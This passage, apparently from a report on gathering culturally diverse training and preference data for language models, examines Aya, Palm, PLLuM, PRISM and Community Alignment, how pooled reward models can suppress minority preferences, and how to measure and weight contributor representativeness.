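The last three rows add up to 21,629 pairs that began outside the project. The 43,641 edits of volunteers' own pairs mostly don't add new questions, because the originals are also in the dataset. Volunteers therefore thought up roughly 138,844 questions, about two-thirds of the dataset's total.

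Some of those questions show what writing from scratch can add. A volunteer asked in Igbo how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival, and the answer describes it as an occasion for gratitude that brings people closer together. The Telugu ambassador told a newspaper that his group included as many poems as it could find in the Sathakam form, which Telugu schools teach and chatbots handle badly. More than one contributor wrote with grandparents.

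Many of the pairs consist of a simple factual question and its answer. In one Portuguese pair, the question is what the capital of the state of Bahia is, and in a Tamil one it is what artificial intelligence is. Such pairs help a model answer in the language but contain little about what the language's speakers approve of. Singh and colleagues also warn that the data leans towards the vocabulary and grammar of news reports, because news is easier to find online than other text in many African languages.

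### When an edited translation counts as human work

The team accepted an edited pair only if the Levenshtein distances from the original prompt and answer added up to at least five. This distance is the fewest single characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, so adding the word "please" to a prompt would be enough.

The rule was meant to keep duplicates out, and it does, but it is a poor test of whether a person wrote the text. If a volunteer corrects five characters of a 300-character machine-translated answer, more than 98% of the text is still machine-translated, yet the pair enters a dataset that its makers describe as human-curated.

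A separate part of the project shows how light corrections can be. For a test set, Cohere hired professionals to correct 200 machine-translated prompts in each of six languages and asked them to change as little as possible. In French they changed 84.5% of the prompts but only about 6% of the words, while in Russian they changed 86.5% of the prompts and about 37% of the words. Aya's volunteers had different instructions because the team wanted richer and longer answers, so their edits were probably heavier. But the acceptance rule doesn't distinguish light corrections from thorough rewrites.

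Even a thorough rewrite may keep the original topic. One English prompt in the test set asked which of "Bleak or Weary" is a species of fish, and NLLB translated the two names into Spanish as "discouraged or tired". A professional restored the fish's name, so the question now makes sense in Spanish, but its topic still comes from an employee of an American company.

Only 3.8% of Aya's pairs are edited translations, so this does little damage to the dataset as a whole, although the share could be much higher in a particular language. The edited translations are hard to separate out because the released data labels every pair as an original or a re-annotation, as Singh and colleagues note on the dataset's card, and does not record what the editor started from. Anyone who wants only text that speakers composed has to drop all 65,270 edits, including the 43,641 that improved other speakers' work.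 A new project could avoid this by storing the source text and the size of the edit with each pair.

Some later projects start from machine drafts on purpose. *InstructLR* (2025) describes a method for producing instruction data in under-resourced languages and applies it to Zarma, a West African language with more than six million speakers. The researchers chose 20 topics, had a language model write instructions in French, and then generated first drafts of the instruction-response pairs in Zarma. The model could respell a French term when Zarma had no common word for it, so "politique" might become "politik". This method produces data quickly, but the instructions come from a model writing in French instead of from Zarma speakers.

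### The Aya Dataset and the Aya Collection

The project also released the Aya Collection, which is easy to confuse with the Aya Dataset. The collection has about 513 million pairs in 114 languages, roughly 2,500 times as many pairs as the dataset, and nearly all of them came from templates and machine translation.

For the templated part, fluent speakers wrote patterns that a program filled in from 44 existing datasets. One Bengali pattern asks for a headline for the article that follows, and its answer is "the headline is" followed by the real headline. A single sentence from a speaker can thus produce thousands of pairs. The patterns add wording from fluent speakers, whereas earlier collections often used English or machine-translated instructions, but the same few words repeat in every pair made from a pattern.

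The rest comes from 19 datasets that NLLB translated into 101 languages. NLLB was trained on single sentences and tends to cut paragraphs short, so the team split each text into sentences, translated them separately and joined the results. They left out Arabic written in Latin letters and Minangkabau written in Arabic letters because the translations had serious errors.

Some of the source material is American. Dolly, one of the 19 datasets, includes a question about why NFL football is called football when players mostly use their hands. When the team chose Dolly prompts for its test set, reviewers rejected that question as too tied to one culture, but the team still translated Dolly into 101 languages for the Collection.

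Volunteers preferred what other volunteers had written. Singh and colleagues found that about 81% of votes on newly written pairs were thumbs up, against about 50% for xP3, with translated datasets in between. The voters belonged to the same community as the writers, so they may have favoured its work, but the gap is large.

The distinction matters most for small languages. Armenian and Māori are in the Collection but not in the Aya Dataset. Chichewa, spoken mainly in Malawi and neighbouring countries, is in the dataset with 688 pairs. *BYOL* (2026), which trained models in Chichewa and Māori, reports no known large human-written instruction dataset for either language. It combined the 688 Chichewa pairs with machine translations of other material, including Aya pairs that volunteers had written in English, Italian, German, French and Spanish. The resulting model's answers in Chichewa may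 therefore reflect Aya's European contributors more than its Chichewa ones.

### How few people wrote each language

The dataset has 14,597 prompt-answer pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. Speakers of Asian languages supplied 58.8% of all contributions and speakers of African languages 27.4%, although 42 of the 101 languages on the original list were European. By share of contributions, the project reached its highest-priority regions.

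The median language had only 15 annotators. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did. Peer review can hardly have worked in those two languages, because the one active contributor both wrote and edited. Even a large group of annotators may be mostly non-native speakers. English had the most annotators, 130, but it was a second language for 95 of them.

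Annotators had no quotas. The average annotator was active on five days, usually soon after joining, and many contributed only one or two pairs. Singh and colleagues suggest several reasons why some groups kept going and others did not, none of which they tested, including how much time people could spare, their beliefs about sharing data and their doubts about whether the technology served their language.

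When one person writes all the data for a language, the dataset presents that person's sense of what is normal to ask, polite to say or not worth mentioning as the whole community's. The data may still be better than nothing, particularly for grammar and vocabulary, but one Sindhi writer's answers are nearly worthless as evidence of what Sindhi speakers believe or value.

The headline figure of 2,997 people in 119 countries counts everyone who registered, while the paper's data card lists 2,007 contributors from 110 countries. Registered users skewed young and male, and 28.5% identified as female. Each prompt-answer pair carries an anonymous user number, so researchers can work out how much of a language's data came from women or older people, but only for contributors among the 1,456 people in the released demographic file.

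The language of a prompt-answer pair is a poor guide to whose culture it describes. The sample entry on the dataset's card is an English question about festivals in Colombo, Sri Lanka. Its writer listed her languages as English and Hausa, which suggests a connection with West Africa rather than Sri Lanka. She may know Colombo well, but the release contains no evidence of it.

### What went wrong

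Some volunteers misunderstood the task. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic by pasting the beginning of a text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, without any instruction. Adding a line such as "complete the following text" would have made them usable. Nobody stopped this in time, which shows that review lagged far behind a prolific contributor and that rewarding quantity with points has drawbacks. Singh and colleagues say that the dataset probably still contains some pairs in the wrong format, and some in the wrong language because the platform had no way to correct a language label.

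War took volunteers away from the languages that most needed them. Burmese started with 35 motivated contributors, who withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar. The Armenian ambassador also left because of a conflict, and Armenian did not make it into the dataset. Power cuts and weak connections ended meetings early for others. The organisers couldn't send thank-you gifts to volunteers in Somalia or Yemen because no carrier would deliver there, and sending a T-shirt to Palestine would have cost about 294 US dollars. Places like these are the hardest for a volunteer project to include, and their languages are often among those with the least data.

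The data mostly lacks dialects. Only 6.6% of users reported speaking one, and the Malay data contains none of the regional dialects common in some Malaysian states. Volunteers disputed some of the coordinators' decisions about what counted as a separate language. Data in a language can also neglect some of the countries where people speak it. Singh and colleagues give the example of French data that covers the food, songs and history of France but neglects Québec, Togo and Senegal. Their own French sample is about an Acadian novelist from Canada, so their data is not entirely limited to France.

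The team also asked for each prompt and its answer to be in a single language so that developers could sort the data easily. But in places like Dakar or Manila, many people switch languages within a conversation, and a model trained on this data has little chance to learn how they do it.

Style guidelines can bring a project's values into the data. Many languages make speakers choose between a formal and an informal "you". The team left this choice to each annotator and told anyone in doubt to imagine what "voice" a language model should have. For gender, the team required all annotators to keep answers neutral when the prompt gave no gender, so a French writer who mentioned a teacher had to use both forms, "un/e enseignant/e". There are good reasons for that rule, but many French speakers don't write this way, and it puts the project's view into data that is supposed to record theirs.

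### Fewer writers with assigned places

A project in a single region can choose its writers more deliberately. *Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 17,411 Arabic prompt-answer pairs that 44 trained native speakers wrote over a year, and all 44 became co-authors. Aya has only about 5,000 Arabic pairs. Researchers had seen the need for native writing when they found that an Arabic model trained on translated English text suggested having a beer after prayer.

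Palm is organized by country instead of language, and covers all 22 Arab countries and 20 topics, such as proverbs, food, celebrations and politics. The team assigned at least two people to each country and tried to choose them from different regions. They spent about three months developing guidelines, tested them on a trial dataset and produced a 100-page manual. At least two people reviewed every prompt-answer pair, and the team met weekly to deal with doubtful sources and repetitive questions. Volunteers wrote 4,211 pairs in ten local dialects, and the rest are in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that schools and news media use.

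This solved several of Aya's problems. Nobody could submit thousands of malformed pairs for long, and the dataset includes dialects because people were assigned to write them. But the countries are still poorly balanced. Eleven countries and a general category account for 92% of the pairs, and the other eleven have about 8%, or roughly 120 pairs each. The team found local members for only 15 countries, so people from neighbouring countries wrote the pairs for Iraq, Libya, Somalia and four others.

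When Alwajih and colleagues tested existing models on Palm, Iraq was among the countries the models seemed to know least about. But no Iraqi had written the questions or the reference answers, so part of the models' apparent lack of knowledge could come from outsiders' ideas of Iraq.

Palm's writers were also a narrow group. All had at least a bachelor's degree, most had an advanced one, and they wrote about 400 pairs each on average. Under the manual, they were to rely on trustworthy sources, which makes the facts more reliable but also makes the answers more like published accounts. A reader learns more about how an educated Sudanese researcher explains a wedding custom than about how people argue over it.

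### Paying the writers

The Polish project PLLuM hired professional annotators, who produced most of its instruction data. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs funded the project in 2024. Polish has far more text than most of Aya's languages, so PLLuM is useful here mainly for its methods.

Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, label each pair by origin, which Aya's release does only partly. They count 47,295 "organic" pairs from human annotators, 33,789 "converted" pairs adapted automatically from existing datasets, and 5,679 "synthetic" pairs from language models. They also capped the pairs from any one converted source, usually at 1,000, because repetitive data makes a model's conversation stiff.

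The PLLuM project's organic category also contains some machine-written text. Annotators adapted several thousand pairs from open datasets and found many of the pairs simplistic or wrong. They also collected over 3,500 dialogues, some by talking to early versions of the PLLuM models and correcting the replies. Paying people gave the project more control over what they wrote, but it still needed to record which words came from a machine.

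The clearest benefit came from a small set of human-written e-mails. In Polish, the first line after "Szanowny Panie," (Dear Sir) should start with a lower-case letter, and no comma should follow the closing phrase. Early versions of the models switched between Polish and English conventions, and fewer than 100 good examples were enough to fix this. An e-mail in the style of GPT-4 opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which sounds foreign in Polish. Human writers can correct such things cheaply if the commissioner knows what to ask for, but attitudes, such as those towards authority, are much harder to specify than punctuation.

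Pęzik and colleagues noticed that their annotators had to learn how chatbots write before they could write instruction data, because the usual chatbot reply has become a style of its own. Aya's volunteers had to do something similar, since the guidelines told them to imagine a model's voice. In both projects, people wrote in their own language but followed a form of conversation that chatbots had already established.

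## Collecting preferences from a varied sample of people

Rating an answer takes less skill and confidence than writing one. A contributor reads several replies from a model and marks how good each one is. Even someone who distrusts their own spelling can do this. The ratings are then used in the last stage of training.

Very few people supplied the ratings behind the early chat models. Kirk and colleagues report that in one collection from Anthropic, 28 people, all living in the United States, gave more than 80% of the feedback. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024) describes a review of 95 papers, which found that feedback came mostly from small groups who did not necessarily represent anyone else. Researchers at the University of Oxford led the PRISM alignment project to collect feedback from a wider range of people.

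### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 adults in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for an hourly wage. Participants had to be fluent in English and, according to their Prolific profiles, live in the country of their birth. Prolific's workers are unevenly spread across countries. Of the eligible workers in Europe, 17% were Portuguese, and all 6,584 in Africa lived in South Africa. A single study open to everyone would have filled up with people from the most active countries, so the team ran 33 smaller studies, almost all limited to one country. They spread the participant slots across world regions and balanced men and women where there were enough of each.

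For the United States and the United Kingdom, they used samples that Prolific matches to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. These samples had 386 and 341 people, together nearly half the total.

Participants first completed a survey that asked for details such as their age, education and job. They described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion. The team first used GPT-4 to sort these answers into broader groups for analysis. It tended to label people who had written "American" as white, so two researchers checked the labels by hand.

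People also wrote a few sentences about their values and a short set of instructions for an ideal AI system, and used sliders to rate how much they cared about particular qualities. Most wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether an AI system should reflect their own values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54.

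After the survey, 1,396 people talked to the models. Each was supposed to hold six conversations, two of each of three types, and chose the type before writing anything. In an unguided conversation, they could raise any subject. In a values-guided one, they had to raise something important to them, such as religion, work or family. In a controversy-guided one, they had to raise something people in their community or country disagree about.

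Up to four models, drawn at random from the 21, answered the opening message without their names showing. People rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not try to match their earlier scores. The team wrote no guidelines on what makes a good answer because they wanted each person's own judgement. Masakhane's labelling projects instead had annotators talk until they agreed.

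The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone, giving two versions of every reply from the second turn on. Participants rated both and could continue for up to ten turns. Because the two versions came from the same model, their scores were higher and closer together than in the first turn, so the later ratings are probably less informative about what people value. At the end, participants judged the model on qualities such as fluency and safety, marked how much each quality had influenced their choice, and wrote a few sentences of feedback. The whole task took 70 minutes on average.

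The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers. An anonymous ID links each rating to the rater's survey profile, so researchers can select the ratings of South African women over 55, for example, or group people by what they wrote about themselves. This link also creates a privacy risk, because participants discussed abortion, marriages and disputes at work, and their country, age and religion narrow down who they are. The terms of use forbid identifying participants, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains.

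### Who raised which topics

The team grouped the opening messages into 22 topics by similarity of meaning to see whether different people start different conversations. About a third of the messages did not fit any topic. The largest topic, managing relationships, had 816 conversations.

The instructions strongly influenced what people talked about. Of the 158 conversations about abortion, 142 were controversy-guided. A commissioner who lets people chat freely will therefore collect far less data about values than one who asks them to discuss controversial topics.

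The topics people raised also varied with their backgrounds. Participants born in the United States made up 23% of the sample but opened 66 of the 158 conversations about abortion, or 42%. Participants born in Britain opened 46 of the 131 conversations about immigration, while those born in the United States opened only 10. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and people over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25.

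Kirk and colleagues then ran a regression for each topic to estimate how much each trait changed the chance that someone would raise it. Of the 638 links they tested between a trait and a topic, 73 (11%) passed a threshold that about six would pass by luck. Some of these differences are therefore real, but they are small. The regressions explained an average of 3% of the variation in topic choice, ranging from 0.8% to 11%. Demographic traits alone explained less than that, because the regressions also included the type of conversation.

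Figures like these are always low when the outcome is a yes or no about a rare topic, so 3% does not mean that background is irrelevant. They also cover only what people raise, not how they rate the answers. Still, they suggest that filling quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and religion does not guarantee a wide range of concerns.

People with different backgrounds also asked the same questions. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants opened with some version of "Does God exist?", and participants who asked near-identical questions still preferred different answers.

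### How rankings moved with the raters

The team ranked the models by how often each beat the others in the same conversation. Cohere's Command came first and GPT-4 ninth, although OpenAI's models did much better on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous answers. Developers have since replaced all 21 models, so the ranking is out of date.

The models' ranking also changed with the participants and the subject of the conversation. PaLM 2, from Google, was second overall but dropped four places among Americans. The smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

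It is hard to know how much of the regional movement in the rankings is real. When the team repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results varied so much that the top ten models were difficult to separate. PRISM has 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia, and with groups that small, a model can move several places by chance. The differences between types of conversation are more reliable, since each type has at least 2,400 conversations.

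People's ratings partly reflected features that had little to do with values. Longer answers and answers that ended with a question, such as an offer to continue, scored higher. Refusals and answers with phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower. Such features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. The rest could come from the content of the answers, the raters' tastes or noise.

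### Who is missing from PRISM

PRISM's participants all worked on one platform, so they were active internet users who chose this task and wanted the pay, and 59% of them had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, which would have excluded nearly half of Aya's volunteers.

About 99% of the text in PRISM is in English, although only 59% of participants were native speakers. The rest described their families or their faith, and judged answers, in a second language. PRISM therefore contains no evidence on whether someone would rate a Spanish or Zulu answer by the same standards as an English one.

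The figure of 75 countries refers to where participants were born, and they lived in 38. Screening was meant to ensure that people lived in their country of birth, but 179 (12%) did not. None of the 19 participants born in Nigeria or the nine born in India lived in those countries at the time, and their views may well differ from those of people who stayed. Another 23 countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, have one participant each.

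Regional labels can mislead for the same reason. Of the 50 PRISM participants born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel, and 91 of the 118 born in Africa came from South Africa. "Middle Eastern preferences" drawn from PRISM are therefore mostly those of Prolific users born in Israel.

The two national samples are better but still only roughly representative, and trimming them to 243 British and 230 American participants did not entirely correct this. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a later preference dataset covering several countries, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards the West.

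### How ratings become a training signal

Developers usually can't train a model on scores from 1 to 100, because one person's 70 may be another's 90. Instead, they turn the scores into pairs. If a participant scored four answers 80, 65, 40 and 10, the developer gets six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The pairs don't show how far apart the scores were.

A reward model, which is usually a language model that outputs a number, then learns to predict the winners. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two answers' scores, r(A) and r(B), matters. If a share p of raters prefer A, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal to p, which gives

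r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

To see how pooling affects a minority, suppose 1,000 people compare two answers to a young man whose father opposes the woman he wants to marry. Answer A advises him to respect his father's wishes, and answer B advises him to decide for himself. Of the raters, 800 belong to a majority group in which 30% prefer A, and 200 belong to a minority group in which 90% prefer A.

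| Raters | Number who prefer A | Share who prefer A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority alone | 240 of 800 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Minority alone | 180 of 200 | 90% | +2.20 |
| Everyone pooled | 420 of 1,000 | 42% | −0.32 |

The pooled reward model scores B slightly higher for everyone, including the minority, who strongly preferred the other answer.

Training then exaggerates the result. Developers normally reward a model for high scores and penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, the optimally trained model's odds of giving A instead of B are its original odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). If the model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of A fall to e^(−3.2), or about 0.04 to 1. The model would then advise respect for the father about 4% of the time, although 42% of all raters and 90% of the minority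 preferred that advice.

Recruiting a more representative sample would not help here. If the minority is 20% of the population, a perfectly representative sample is also 20% minority and produces exactly these numbers. A would come out ahead only if the minority made up more than a third of the raters, and then the majority's preference would be lost instead.

Worse, a developer cannot detect this problem from pooled pairs. The data would look identical if 42% of every group had preferred A, but a mild lean that everyone shares calls for a quite different response than a sharp split between two communities. A developer can tell the two apart only if each rating includes some information about the rater, as PRISM's ratings do. The developer can then fit separate scores for each group and adapt the answers, or train the model to explain both views when groups disagree this strongly.

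PRISM includes a real case like the example. Kirk and colleagues had small groups of participants choose the model they rated highest, then checked how well it suited other people. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to do worse. When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the whole population was at least as good as when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off. No model suited most people. The most popular one in the American sample was the favourite in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, usually against three others.

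### Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that PRISM's 21 models expressed similar values in their answers, even though they came from six providers. PRISM's design could not avoid this problem.

The team, mostly at Meta, first surveyed people to find out what they want. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers in their own language. One answer was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model. The other three were written to differ, with two taking opposite sides on a question of values and one balanced.

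Most of the prompts tested two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. In all five countries, people's choices centred on the balanced answers, but substantial numbers fell in each of the four corners formed by the two dimensions.

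The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 current models and had GPT-4o judge where the replies fell on the two value dimensions. In English, almost all the replies were secular and self-expressive, whichever company had built the model. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models' bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned towards traditional and survival values.

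The 41% figure is less precise than it looks. Each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven choices, so some of the spread is due to chance. A person who clicked at random would land near the middle and count as someone the models fail. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which people preferred the ordinary Llama reply, although the team also plots the results with those cases included. Neither limitation explains why 21 different models ended up in the same corner.

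Asking a model for more answers doesn't fix this. Developers usually get several replies to a prompt by sampling, which means running the model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words. Averaged across models, a set of four sampled answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness changed the wording but didn't reliably change the values the answers expressed.

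Zhang and colleagues propose prompting the model once to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" instead of running it four times. Because the model writes all four together, each answer makes a similar one less likely, which they call negatively correlated sampling. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, even though the prompt doesn't mention either.

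To check that this mattered for training, the team had GPT-4o act as a rater on PRISM's prompts, always choosing the answer closest to one assigned value, such as tradition. Models trained on its choices among PRISM's original answers barely moved towards that value, even though a single fixed preference should be easy to learn. Models trained on its choices among contrasting answers from a single Llama model clearly did move towards it. PRISM's ratings would therefore have carried little of its participants' variety, however varied the participants were.

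The team then built Community Alignment, a dataset made with real people. A data-labelling company hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, trained them, tested their attention and checked the reasons they gave. The annotators held conversations of two to four turns in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. In the opening turn, they chose among three contrasting answers and one ordinary Llama reply. Some opening prompts were fixed, and annotators wrote others.

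| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 38 of residence, 75 of birth | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Language | About 99% English | 66% of comparisons in other languages |
| Turns in which someone compared answers | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People who rated the same prompt | Normally 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
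| Balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 people in 2 countries | 2,215 people in 5 countries |
| Opening answers | Independent replies from up to four models | Three contrasting replies and one ordinary one |

The overlap between raters is an advance over PRISM. When ten people judge the same four answers, a researcher can see directly whether a community is split. In PRISM, almost every prompt has one rater, so researchers have to infer any disagreement from the ratings of people who asked similar things.

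India and Brazil are also much better represented in Community Alignment than in PRISM, which had nine participants born in India and one in Brazil. *PLURAL* used Community Alignment as a point of comparison and kept only the prompts that annotators had written themselves, because the fixed ones may not involve values. That still left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, compared with about 18,000 for each country in *PLURAL* itself.

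Community Alignment is much better than PRISM for studying how people within a country disagree, but it gives up breadth. It includes no African country, and its five languages all have large written literatures. Its single Indian sample rated answers in Hindi or English, so it provides little information about Tamil or Santali speakers. The dataset is no help for most of the communities that Masakhane and Aya tried to reach.

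### Choosing from answers that models wrote

All preference data of this kind has a limit: raters can choose only among the answers that models write. Community Alignment's contrasting answers ease this limit but do not remove it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, devout raters cannot choose it, however many are recruited. They will pick among the secular replies by tone or length, and the reward model will learn those preferences instead.

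Adding raters from more countries does not help if none of the answers they are shown is one they would want, so a commissioner can spend the whole budget on recruitment and still collect a narrow set of preferences. The answers need checking before anyone rates them. In a trial run, a few people from the community could read the answers to 50 prompts and mark each prompt that has no answer they would want.

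Raters who dislike all four answers in PRISM can partly object by marking them all "Terrible" on the slider. That objection is lost when a developer converts the scores into pairs, because a 5 over a 3 then counts the same as a 95 over a 60. Community Alignment's annotators had to pick a winner even when all the options were poor.

Contrasting answers give people a wider choice, but the contrasts are still limited to what a model can produce. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned many values but don't express them by default. This is convincing for religious and secular replies, because English text is full of both. It is less convincing for the way a Damara grandmother in Namibia would console a neighbour, because hardly any text exists from which a model could have learned it. A model asked for a "traditional" answer may produce an outsider's idea of tradition, and people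 who hold traditional views may reject it for that reason. Their ratings would then wrongly suggest that they reject the values they hold.

Ziems and colleagues observe that annotators' judgements shape what a model learns to value, but that managers and clients often choose which values to put first. Whoever generates the options that contributors choose between has a similar influence, possibly without realising it.

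Free text lets people mention what the options lack. In PRISM's survey, 332 people used a free-text box to add qualities the researchers had not listed. One wanted an AI system that "Is sensitive to indigenous view" and another wanted one to "reflect Western cultural norms". Community Alignment's annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. A developer who trains only on the choices loses this information.

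A strong argument for ratings is that they record judgements people might never write down. Many Tamazight speakers on the Awal platform thought their spelling wasn't good enough for a permanent record, but they could have said which of two replies was ruder. Many of Aya's written pairs were plain facts, such as the capital of a Brazilian state, whereas a rater who prefers one answer about marriage to another makes a value judgement, even if a small one.

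People are also not very good at describing their preferences in advance. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants called important in the survey and those they gave as reasons for their choices in conversation. Someone may sincerely want cautious answers but prefer a blunt one in a particular conversation. The mismatch could also arise because, for example, a person who cares about safety never raised a subject where it mattered. Either way, written statements alone would have given a different picture of these people.

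Ratings would be poor evidence of judgement if people chose whichever answers agreed with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested for this in the English part of Community Alignment by comparing each chosen answer with the rejected ones. The chosen answer was more agreeable in 16.5% of the 9,432 comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, so the annotators showed almost no preference for agreeable answers. The two answers were equally agreeable in most of the other comparisons, which limits what the test could detect. Like other online contributors, raters could also hand the task to a chatbot, in which case their choices would not reflect human judgement.

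A project could also combine writing and rating by having speakers write one of the four answers and other members of the community compare it with three from models. This would cost more than generating all four with Llama, and raters might recognise the human answer by its style. But at least one answer would come from someone who knows how people in that community console a neighbour.

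## Judging whom the contributors represent

Masakhane, Aya and PRISM report how many people took part and how many countries they came from. These counts are little help in judging whose views the data contains. To judge that, a commissioner has to name the population the data is for, compare the contributors with it, measure how much of the work a few people did, and weight the results. Some differences between the contributors and everyone else will remain after these steps, and for value data those are often the differences that matter.

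### Naming the population and comparing contributors with it

"Tamil speakers" can mean everyone who grew up speaking Tamil, the people who read it, or the people likely to use a chatbot in it. A system can also affect people who never use it, and Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctors use a model to take notes. The commissioner should decide which group the contributors are meant to represent before recruiting, because afterwards it is tempting to define the population as whoever took part.

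The Reuters Institute's *Country and market data* (2026), part of an annual survey of how people get news, is unusually clear about whom its samples represent. It describes those from India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as representative of younger English speakers, because the survey was in English. The data is useful with that label, but presenting the Nigerian sample as "what Nigerians think" would mislead people.

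The next step is to compare contributors with the population on traits that have good figures, usually age, sex, region and schooling from a census or household survey. Checking only one or two traits can make a group look more representative than it is. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the people who rated answers for Anthropic's 2022 preference data were split almost equally between men and women, but about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a degree.

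The comparison should count items as well as people. If women make up 40% of a project's contributors but write 15% of its answers, a model trained on those answers learns mostly from men.

### How many people the data amounts to

Suppose five people wrote 1,000 answers between them, and their shares were 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. To find the effective number of contributors, square each person's share p, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

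effective number of contributors = 1 / Σp²

The squares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.415, so the effective number of contributors is 1/0.415, or about 2.4. The total is the chance that two answers drawn at random (returning the first before drawing the second) come from the same person. If all five people had written equal amounts, that chance would be 0.2 and the effective number would be 5.

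This formula treats everything one person writes as an expression of a single outlook, which is too strict. If ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same person and n is the number of answers, the effective number becomes

1 / (ρΣp² + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ at 0.5, the five people count as 4.8 independent answers, which is still very few for a dataset of 1,000. This matters a lot for views on marriage but hardly at all for spelling and grammar, where fluent speakers mostly agree.

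Twenty-eight people contributed more than 80% of one Anthropic collection, so its effective number cannot exceed 44, even if they shared that work equally and countless others supplied the rest. In Aya, Zulu and Sindhi each have an effective number of 1. Anyone can calculate the figure for the other languages from the user numbers in the release.

Capping each of the five writers at 100 answers leaves 400 of the 1,000 and nearly doubles the effective number of writers, to 4.6. It makes sense to use the capped set for anything meant to reflect opinion and keep the full set for language training, since discarding 60% of a scarce language's data would be foolish when the goal is fluency.

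### Weighting and what it costs

Weighting gives some people's answers more influence so that the weighted sample matches the population's make-up. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a sample is 70% male and the population is half male and half female, each man gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each woman 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

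The correction makes the results less precise, because they now depend more heavily on fewer people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 people in this example, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 1,190, so the effective sample size is 840, a modest loss. Kish's formula is the same calculation as the effective number of contributors, but it uses each person's share of the total weight instead of their share of the items.

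Weighting sharply reduces a sample's effective size when a large group is nearly absent. If 60% of a population has only primary schooling or less, but 5% of the sample does, each of those people needs a weight of 12. A sample of 1,500 then has an effective size of about 204, and 75 people determine 60% of the result. A developer can apply the same weights in training by using those people's ratings 12 times as often, but this adds no new opinions and may teach the model the quirks of 75 individuals.

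Survey researchers usually trim extreme weights for this reason and accept that some imbalance will remain. According to a conference summary from WAPOR, the World Association for Public Opinion Research, researchers had to trim unstable weights in a survey of 6,005 web-panel volunteers in six countries, including Egypt, India and South Africa.

Kish's figure measures lost precision only. It says nothing about whether the weighted answer is right.

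### Groups too small to measure

A sample can match the census perfectly and still be nearly useless for a small minority. In a census-representative sample of 1,500, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about 15 members. The 95% margin of error for a share p among n randomly chosen people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which for 15 people and an even split comes to about 25 percentage points. If half of them prefer an answer, the true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The margin for the whole sample is 2.5 points, so the precise headline figure gives no hint of how little anyone knows about the minority. PRISM's samples were smaller. Kirk and colleagues note that Prolific needed a pool of at least 300 people for a census match, and 300 people would include three from such a group.

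Reducing the minority's margin of error to 5 points takes about 385 of its members, and a proportional sample would need 38,500 people to include that many. It is far cheaper to recruit the 385 deliberately alongside 1,485 people from the majority, then weight the minority down to 1% for any national figure. The national estimate loses no precision, since the effective sample size is still a little over 1,500.

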